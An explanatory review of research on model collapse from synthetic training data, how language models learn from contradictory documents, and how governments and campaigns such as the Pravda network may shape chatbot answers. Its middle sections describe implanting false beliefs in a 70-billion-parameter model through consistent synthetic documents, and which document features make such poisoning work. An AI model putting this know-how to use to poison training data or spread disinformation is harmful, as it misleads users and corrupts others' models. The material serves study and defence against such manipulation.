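In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly a model improves when each round's new data mixes real and synthetic examples that nobody can tell apart. They first studied a learner that estimates an average, weighting every example equally. If less than half of the new data is synthetic, the learner's squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t* over *t* rounds, as it would with only real data. Above half, the error falls more slowly. At 75%, it falls in proportion to 1/√*t*, so halving it takes four times as many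 rounds instead of twice as many.

For classification, such as sorting mushrooms into edible and poisonous, improvement can stop once more than half the data is synthetic. Suppose the current model labels a deadly white mushroom edible. If 60% of new labels come from that model, most new labels for the mushroom will be wrong, and a learner that fits the majority will repeat the mistake. Amin and colleagues show that other methods can recover the truth whenever less than 100% of the data is synthetic, but their proof ignores how much computation those methods require.

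Models can also learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a system as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to each model that trains on it. Collapse here means doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of real data. If model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains on both A's output and human data, A collapses, and so does B, because the errors in A's output keep growing. A model can avoid collapse without seeing human data directly if all its sources trace back to something stable. But a stable source may be a model that no longer changes, so it isn't necessarily right.

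Training several models instead of one could also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. After each round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it again. The single model did best at first because it had the most data, but over ten rounds the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. One likely reason is that different models make partly different mistakes, which offset one another in the pooled text, much as independent raters' mistakes do in a majority vote. The study did not test whether the models retained particular facts.

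### Do models lose facts while staying fluent?

Perplexity mostly reflects common words and phrases, so it is a poor measure of what a model knows. Keisha and colleagues tested factual knowledge directly, using Google's Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They repeatedly fine-tuned it on data that was 25%, 50% or 100% its own continuations, with Wikipedia text making up the rest. After each generation, they asked it 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography, world religions and US history.

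Accuracy fell before the model lost its ability to answer in the requested format, so for a time it gave confident, well-formed answers that were wrong. The decline came sooner with more synthetic text, and with 100% synthetic text the model eventually produced gibberish. In one run with 50% synthetic text, the model answered a question about ancient Indian politics correctly in the first generation, but by the eleventh it gave a wrong answer with a probability of 98%.

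This pattern is worrying because a developer who checked only fluency would miss the loss. But the evidence is limited. With 100 questions in a subject, chance can easily shift a score by five percentage points. None of the three synthetic shares tested was 0%, so ordinary forgetting during repeated fine-tuning could explain some of the decline. The paper also defines its mixing parameter as the synthetic share in the main text but as the human share in the appendix, which makes the comparison between mixtures less certain.

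Le had more control over the facts, inventing 2,000 people and assigning each to one of 50 cities so that OPT-125M could not have learned the answers beforehand. In each generation's text, the 200 best-known people each appeared hundreds of times, while the 1,000 most obscure each appeared about once. A model trained entirely on fresh, accurate text named the right city for 55% of people. In later generations, accuracy fell to 32% when half the text was fresh and the previous model had written the rest, to 19% with 30% fresh text, and to 11% with 10%.

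Those models all started from the original OPT-125M. When each generation instead started from its predecessor, accuracy with 30% fresh text rose to 65%, above the 55% for entirely fresh text, because the model could add new facts to those it had already learned. The advantage shrank when the facts changed, and copying could then produce outdated answers as well as gaps. When 40% of people moved between generations, accuracy fell to 28%, and the model named a former city for 21% of people. For models that started from OPT-125M, those figures were 12% and 8%.

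Le describes both effects with one equation. Let *q* be the share of facts that a generation has right, *φ* the chance that its fresh text supplies a given fact, *σ* the chance that copying preserves one, and *u* the chance that a fact changes. Then

*q*(next) = *φ* + (1 − *φ*) × *σ* × (1 − *u*) × *q*(now).

If fresh text supplies 30% of facts and copying preserves 90%, accuracy settles at 81% in an unchanging world. If 10% of facts change per generation, it settles at 69%. For models trained from scratch, Le estimated *φ* and *σ* from the runs in which facts stayed the same and used them to predict accuracy in the runs in which facts changed. The predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for people mentioned a few times per generation. The equation worked poorly for models that inherited their predecessor's parameters.

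Neither experiment kept all the earlier text, so they don't show how many facts a model would lose if all of it were kept. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues tested a more realistic form of training, in which an existing model continues pretraining on new text. Accuracy fell consistently when the synthetic share was high, and selecting better synthetic text prevented only part of the loss.

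### What is known about larger models

The language models in these multi-generation experiments had at most about 2 billion parameters, where the size is known. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, but for only one generation. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text, both written by a model with 7 billion parameters. One kind was existing web pages rephrased in a clear encyclopaedic style or as questions and answers. The other was new "textbooks" written from keywords or outlines.

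Replacing a third of the web text with rephrased pages let models reach the same loss on human text five to ten times faster when the training budget was large. Rephrased pages alone were no better than web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks was also worse. A billion-parameter model trained on one-third textbooks overtook one trained only on web text after about 20 billion fragments, but this advantage seemed to shrink as models grew.

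These results show that a substantial share of synthetic text does not always damage a model. But the web text in the comparison was unfiltered, which made it easier to improve on, and the tests measured how well models predicted text across many subjects, not whether they retained rare facts.

There is even less direct evidence about the largest current models. Leading models have continued to improve as AI text has spread across the web, so there has been no general collapse. They could still have lost knowledge of facts that few benchmarks cover. Measuring such losses would require training large models on matched datasets with and without the synthetic text, then testing them on facts of known rarity. A laboratory could do this, but it would be expensive.

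### Why checked synthetic data can help

Rephrasing differs from unrestricted copying because each new page starts from a human document. The model can remove clutter or explain a point more clearly while the facts still come from the original. A model that writes a textbook from a few keywords has to take the facts from its own parameters, including any errors. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Microsoft's Phi models, which relied on textbook-style data, acknowledged limited factual grounding and a greater risk of invented claims.

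Checking a model's output before training on it is another way to add information. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of arithmetic problems, and a checker accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, the checker accepts 57 correct ones and two wrong ones, so the accepted set is about 97% correct. A new model can learn from solutions that are far more reliable than the old model's average output, because the checker adds information about which ones are correct.

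The benefit depends on the checker making different errors from the model. If the checker were a second model with the same false beliefs, it might accept 95% of the wrong solutions as well, and the accepted set would still be 60% correct. A developer who trusted that set would have the same problem as one whose annotators all believed white mushrooms were safe.

Some common filters don't check correctness. Le tried keeping the half of each model's output to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations of OPT-125M, only 5% of rare words remained in the training text, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The filter favoured typical text, so it removed unusual statements whether or not they were true. In the simpler word-counting models, favouring rare words preserved more of them but made predictions of human text worse, because it also preserved unusual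 mistakes.

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* argues that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse without an outside check. Le's result doesn't refute the theorem, because the likelihood of a passage is not the same as confidence that its claims are correct. But the theorem can help in practice only if the model's confidence reflects whether its claims are correct, and the confidently wrong answers that Keisha and colleagues found show that it may not.

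Arithmetic and computer code are relatively easy to check because a program can test the answer, but checking whether a village has a Roman bridge requires a reliable record or a visit. Le's theoretical model suggests that people may do less of this work as AI answers improve. It assumes that people either find out for themselves or ask the AI for free, whichever leaves them better off. If finding out costs 30% of what a correct answer is worth, people switch between the two until the AI is right 70% of the time. At that point, both choices are equally good, and people are no better off than before the AI existed.

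That result assumes that learning for oneself is equally hard for everyone. When the difficulty varies, the people who would find it hardest still gain. Easy checking helps more broadly. If verifying an answer takes effort worth 5% of the answer's value, and people look further only when it is wrong, the model's accuracy settles at about 93%, partly because what they then publish is correct. Le has tested this only in simulations.

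## When documents contradict each other, which version does a model learn?

A model trained on contradictory documents tends to learn all the versions, giving each a probability close to its share of the text. It still often answers correctly, partly because mistakes tend to differ from one another, so each usually has a smaller share than the correct version. But a false claim that many documents repeat in the same form can have a large share too. In experiments, models readily learned such claims, even from documents that carried a warning, unless the claim contradicted something very well known.

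### Frequency matching

Pretraining rewards frequency matching: as in the Crimea example, a model does best by giving each answer its share of the documents, whichever answer is right. With "Ukraine" in 70 documents and "Russia" in 30, a model that gives "Ukraine" the probability *q* has an average loss of

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*).

The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. A model that gave "Ukraine" a probability of 99% would have a loss of 1.39, because each of the 30 Russian versions would add a large penalty.

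The answers users see also depend on how the program chooses words from the model's probabilities. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, the model will answer "Russia" 30% of the time. If it always takes the most probable word, the model will always answer "Ukraine", even though only 70% of the documents give that answer.

A model that gives its most probable answer can be right even when most documents are wrong. Suppose 30% of documents give the right year for a battle, and the other 70% are spread evenly over 14 wrong years. Each wrong year appears in only 5% of the documents, so the right year is the most probable answer. If the 70% all gave the same wrong year, the model would output that year instead.

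### Clues from the rest of the page

A model can also learn to tell true statements from false ones because reliable pages tend to be reliable throughout. Suppose half of all pages are careful, with 95% of their statements true, and half are careless, with 55% true. A statement on a randomly chosen page then has a 75% chance of being true. If the first five statements on the page are true, the chance for the next one rises to 93%. If instead the first statement is false, the chance for the second falls to 59%. A model that tracks whether the earlier statements were true will therefore predict the next one better.

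In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed this happening in a very small model. They trained it on text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Over a longer period, its internal activity came to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained language models.

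But the same training rewards a model for continuing a carelessly written page just as carelessly. The ability to separate true from false helps users only if something else, such as post-training, makes the model answer as if it were continuing a carefully written page. The method also helps little when each side of a dispute is internally consistent. A Russian and a Ukrainian article about Crimea may each agree fully with other articles from the same country.

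### Right and wrong mathematics

In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how the kind of error affects what a model learns. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to arithmetic, algebra and calculus problems. In the main experiment, each problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the time. For some models, the wrong solutions contained a random error, such as a changed sign. For others, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, such as *a* × *b* = *a* × (*b* − 1).

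Krestnikov found that when the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability divided between it and every wrong answer the error-making program could have produced. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size, receiving between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to differences in solution length.

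The models' preference then depended on how common the false rule was. They preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

### Why a simpler test exaggerates the preference for truth

The advantage of 59% over 50% is modest. An earlier version of the paper reported a much stronger preference because it relied on pairwise tests, which compare the correct answer with a single wrong one and measure how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. The same 86-million-parameter model did so 77.6% of the time.

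Suppose half of the solutions in a model's training data give 17 × 6 as 102, and the other half are divided equally among five wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives 102 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. 102 beats each wrong answer in a pairwise comparison, so the model gets a perfect score even though it puts half of its probability on wrong answers. If the wrong solutions had all followed one rule, they would have given the same wrong answer, which would also have a probability of 50%, and a model that matched the frequencies would score no better than chance. The test would therefore show a large difference between random and consistent errors even for a model with no preference for truth.

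Because of this problem, Krestnikov no longer counts two experiments as evidence for the paper's original explanation, compression. Minimising −log *p* is equivalent to finding the shortest code for a text. A model can encode a correct rule briefly but has to memorise random errors one by one. On this explanation, the preference for truth should grow as the false alternatives become harder to describe.

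One experiment increased the number of false rules competing with the correct one. In the first version of the paper, pairwise accuracy rose from 46.6% with one false rule to 88.3% with ten. The other experiment kept a single false rule but gave it an increasingly long table of constants. In both, the pairwise results improved because the model was less able to predict which wrong answer would appear and so spread its probability over more of them, while the correct answer's share of the total probability stayed flat or fell.

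According to the revised paper, which version a model learns depends on whether it can predict the error. Krestnikov trained larger models on wrong answers drawn from a fixed set of alternatives. In some corpora the wrong answer was chosen at random, and in others it depended on a digit in the problem, which a model could learn to use.

| Wrong solutions in the training text | Correct answer's share, 418M parameters | Correct answer's share, 3.08B parameters |
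|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Picked by a digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 99.0% |

The third row could mean that the models came to favour the false system, or only that they became less sure of the correct answer. In a model of similar size, the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer that the digit picked out, by 65% to 35%. Krestnikov's saved results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

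The whole study has other limits. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards, and nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, where a correct rule links thousands of problems. No such rule gives a country's capital, so a model has to memorise it much as it would memorise an error. The measure is also unreliable for the smallest models. One with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64.1% of the probability to correct answers even when it had seen no wrong solutions, so a slight preference for truth could have gone unnoticed. Models did favour the correct rule over one false rule that was built differently from the others, for reasons that remain unclear.

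Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia text consistently, so that a given city always became the same other city. Models with up to 86 million parameters preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of comparisons, which agrees with the mathematical result. Propaganda campaigns also usually plant errors that are consistent in this way.

### Implanting a false fact in a large model

Much larger models can also learn false claims from consistent documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, then had a language model turn it into 40,000 documents of about 500 word fragments each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the result. They repeated this for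 24 false claims of four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf tour |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| An egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

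Repeating a sentence is weak evidence that a model has absorbed it, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth. They tested generality by setting tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, after training a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to program a smart oven. They tested robustness by telling the model that its recent training contained a falsehood and asking it to answer from common sense, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also examined internal representations with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false statement.

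The implanted claims usually passed the tests of generality and robustness, except for some of the egregious ones. In a separate experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, reasoning for longer made little difference, and the model reversed its position partway through in no more than about 10% of cases. Training implanted some claims only partly. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

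Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter kind of probe, which Slocum and colleagues trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, caught most of them. But it missed all the claims about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still have believed the claims that were caught, because the probe may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, such as an unusually high number of words expressing surprise.

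The experiment shows what a model can learn, but its conditions favored the false version. The model read the false documents after its ordinary training, and they made up half of what it read at that stage. The 40,000 web pages were selected at random, so few can have contradicted the claim. The effect typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious claims. In pretraining, the same false documents would be a tiny part of the corpus, and thousands of accurate ones might contradict them.

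### Consistency, credibility and warnings

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out what made them effective. They started with drafts that were vague, contradicted the invented world in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the drafts more consistent and direct greatly increased belief in the claim, while making them look realistic had much less effect.

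Apparent credibility also had little effect. The results were the same when the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is uncertain.

Most surprisingly, two kinds of warning weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. The first was a notice at the start of each document that it was synthetic text "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The second added an explanation of exactly which parts were false. The model could interpret the notices, since it readily identified the documents as false when asked about them directly.

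The training formula partly explains this. It still rewards the model for predicting the false sentences that follow a warning, and nothing in it penalizes the model for repeating them in its answers elsewhere. A model could in principle learn to produce the claim only after a warning, but this one evidently did not.

An instruction to pretend worked better. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that opened with a list of false facts and an instruction to act as if they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model gave the true answers again. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction gave only partial protection when it was at the top of a document instead of a conversation.

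Developers who keep a debunked article in the training data may therefore need to do more than label it "false". However, Slocum and colleagues tested documents that argued for the claim beneath a short notice. A model could learn something different from a fact-check that disputes the claim throughout.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Earlier research suggested that models do learn to discount unreliable sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about famous people, with their names replaced by random aliases. Separate documents stated who each alias was. Those that opened with one meaningless six-character tag were always right, and those that opened with another were always wrong. The answers provided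 evidence of which documents were right. For example, an answer saying that "xyz" was a queen would support a document identifying xyz as Cleopatra.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags, but with no questions to check them against. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to take more from the reliable source without being programmed to. The difference was small but statistically significant, and was greater in larger models.

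The model also absorbed some of the unreliable source's claims. When the researchers made the reliable source correct only 95% of the time, the model absorbed its false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. When asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained.

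In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues cite this work and report no strong effect of credibility. The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the alias experiment, the tag perfectly predicted whether a definition would help with other training text. The institution names in *Believe It or Not* carried no such information, because all the documents supported the same claim. That study also compared respected sources only with invented sources and with no source, not with notoriously bad ones. An effect as small as the one Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured could also disappear among 40,000 documents that all agree.

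The results on warnings are harder to reconcile, since a notice that a document is false is about as clear a sign of unreliability as a writer could give. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on statements with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested on a person's name, but not when tested on details such as the country where the person had lived. Together, the two studies suggest that a source's record can affect learning if other training text confirms it, while the meaning of a label has a weaker effect than a human reader would expect. The evidence for learned trust comes only from artificial datasets, so we don't know how important such trust is in ordinary pretraining.

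Some evidence also suggests that models do not retain where they learned something. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to detect, as the model answered a question about an alias, which tag had introduced that alias. With the standard wording of the definitions, the probe did no better than guessing. The tag had influenced how much the model learned from a definition, but the model was probably not looking up the source when it answered.

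### When the documents come with the question

Results about training don't necessarily apply to retrieval, which chatbots use when they search the web. In retrieval, a program fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model's parameters don't change, and its input can include the website's name next to the claim.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models favour some kinds of source over others when documents conflict. The researchers gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that disagreed about a detail of an invented person, building or event, such as the person's nationality. They then added an invented source to each table and measured how much the model's probabilities shifted. They showed every pair in both orders because the order often affects which table a model favours. Overall, the models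 ranked government bodies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media users in three arrangements:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift caused by the extra support | Version the models preferred |
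|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 34 points | Social media |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6 points | Government |

Two independent witnesses are better evidence than one, so the first result makes some sense. But showing one user's table twice had nearly the same effect, even though it adds no evidence. A single table shared by two users had little effect, so the models were influenced mainly by how often the text appeared. Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

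Extra training worked better. The researchers taught Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice, and added a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between government and social media sources, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7. A program could have deleted the duplicate table in this experiment, but copies of a claim on the web often differ in wording, and the study did not test whether the training helps with those. The study also had the models choose an answer without reasoning first.

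### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, a benchmark of media literacy, set tasks closer to what a research assistant does. They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. The prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. These are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction:

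| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when fan fiction is the only source | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Follow *Britannica* when fan fiction contradicts it | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Write a summary without using the fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The last three models in the table reason at length before answering, and they resolved direct contradictions much better than GPT-4o did. But although o3 nearly always chose *Britannica* over fan fiction when the two disagreed, it almost never declined to answer when it had only fan fiction. Contradictory documents seem to prompt models to compare sources in a way that a single document does not. This matters for obscure subjects, where the only page a search finds may be planted or mistaken.

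When asked, all the models could identify the better sources. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as creative writing that needed corroboration, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" found only in the story. In a test with real news articles, to which the researchers had added contradictory details, Gemini described Reuters as more trustworthy than an unknown source but still answered "I don't know".

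The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have much lower error rates. The tasks were also simple, with at most two relevant documents at a time. Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that part of the problem comes from pretraining, which usually uses text with no record of its source, and they suggest attaching the source to the text during training.

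## Can governments and campaigns change what models say by changing the web?

Models readily learn claims that many documents repeat in the same form, so anyone who can fill the web with consistent text may be able to influence them. Governments that control the news in their own language probably influence models this way already. An experiment shows that training on state-scripted articles can make a model's answers more favourable to a government, and commercial models show the pattern we would expect if they had learned from such text. There is much less evidence that covert campaigns have changed models through training. The best-known campaign, Russia's Pravda network, has appeared mainly in the pages that chatbots retrieve from the web.

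### From government script to chatbot

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence through six linked studies, five of them about China. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that followed central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought.

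They first looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared five-word sequences with an article in the collections at a level where human reviewers usually suspected copying. Among documents that named political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

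Documents that matched state text outnumbered those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. But this compares copies of state text anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12% of the documents matching state text came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

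Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised the material. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The phrases were therefore probably in their training data, though not necessarily in the original articles.

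The third study is the only one that changed a model's training text, so it provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles that followed a government script
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates
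- ordinary Chinese web pages

They then asked each new model 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether the new model's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% we would expect if nothing had changed. The other two sets had a weaker effect.

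That figure measures how often the answers shifted, not how far, so a slight but consistent change in tone could produce the same figure. But some changes were large. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China "a democratic country". The model trained on ordinary web pages still said yes.

The conditions also made the model easier to influence. It was trained on the scripted articles last, when text tends to have more effect, and its training data included little other Chinese text to offset them. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. It does not measure how much state media has changed any commercial model.

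### Asking the same question in two languages

A model tends to draw more heavily on training text in the language of the question. If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers, translated so that both were in the same language, without knowing which came from the question asked in Chinese. They judged the answer from the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

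The researchers repeated the test on four models, using a language model as the judge. The Chinese answer was more favourable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88% for the larger Claude Opus, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions from real users, including 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

The sixth study went beyond China and covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

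These comparisons are correlational. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result could have other explanations. For example, people writing in Chinese might describe China more favourably even without state intervention. But the researchers argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together. In the third study, scripted articles had more effect than unscripted articles about similar events, so the script seems to matter. But that result doesn't measure how much of GPT-4o's language gap comes from scripts.

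Press freedom may also make coverage more negative, since competition between news outlets can increase the demand for negative stories. Countries with little press freedom differ in other ways too, and developers may put more effort into post-training in some languages than in others. A general difference in tone between languages is a less likely explanation, because the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 countries' languages.

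The main audits used models from 2023 to 2025, but Waight and colleagues report replicating the memorisation test and the language comparisons on the newest models available at publication. They describe the influence so far as indirect and probably unintentional, because the state wrote its articles for human readers. A government can have a stronger effect by regulating a developer directly. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the researchers' questions.

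### Languages with little other text

State media can make up a much larger share of the web in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, the archive of 118 million state media articles, comes from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training datasets based on Common Crawl. It classifies outlets as independent, like the BBC, or state-controlled, like Russia's RT. The last column below multiplies the other two figures.

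| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The "controlled" category also includes the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe. Some controlled pages may therefore criticise the government of the country where most speakers of the language live.

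The Chinese figure is just 0.2%, but it counts only pages on state media outlets' own sites. In Waight and colleagues' data, matching documents made up 1.64% of the total, but only 12% of those matches came from known government and news sites, which is also about 0.2% of the total. The two datasets differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting only outlets' own pages misses most of the copies.

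In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last part of the rise, from about 60%, happened mainly because independent outlets began to block web crawlers. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose much less, from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

Training a model on a lot of text from one side does not guarantee that it will take that side. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models that shared a base model but had extra training for different language communities. When asked in Russian about ten disputed wartime narratives, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

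The archive's researchers also tested retrieval by asking four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, with and without articles from the archive. When a question in one country's language came with only that country's state media articles, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with the outlets' English-language articles, which are mainly for foreign readers. When the researchers pooled articles from all the claimant countries, the answers became more consistent across languages.

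State media also reduced factuality, defined in the study as agreement with Wikipedia, in eight of 16 settings and increased it in two. Wikipedia articles increased it in seven of eight, but the definition gave them an advantage. A lower score on a disputed border also doesn't necessarily mean the model's answer was wrong.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counted 150 sites. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers filter such sites out of their training data. Few people seem to read the sites, so researchers suspect they are really aimed at machines, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

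NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread (The Decoder). In March 2025, it reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Its report referred to the chatbots' "retrieved data" (quoted in Meduza, 2025), although many readers took the result as evidence of corrupted training data.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times each, from each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

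They attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. On this view, the chatbot searches for something obscure, finds only a Pravda page and uses it. All 34 citations appeared in answers about narrow claims, such as detailed stories about biological laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers about the three claims that major news outlets had widely debunked.

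This is a convincing account of the citations, but it explains few of the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Gemini had the highest rate of false answers, 13.5%, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Alyukov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models invented some of the false answers. Citations also mostly reflect what a search returned, so they are weak evidence of what a model learned in training.

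A data void and a deliberate campaign can also jointly influence what models say, as Lawfare argues. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites do not seem to target voids, because they copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the topic. But a network that copies material this indiscriminately will fill many voids without targeting them.

### Why the audits disagree

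Later audits have found rates from under 10% to about 70%, largely because they asked different questions. For the largest, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin propaganda even when the questions came from it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

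*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes an audit by the think tank Demos that used more extreme material. Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers, and rejected or debunked them in 52%. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model that was available only to developers.

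The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

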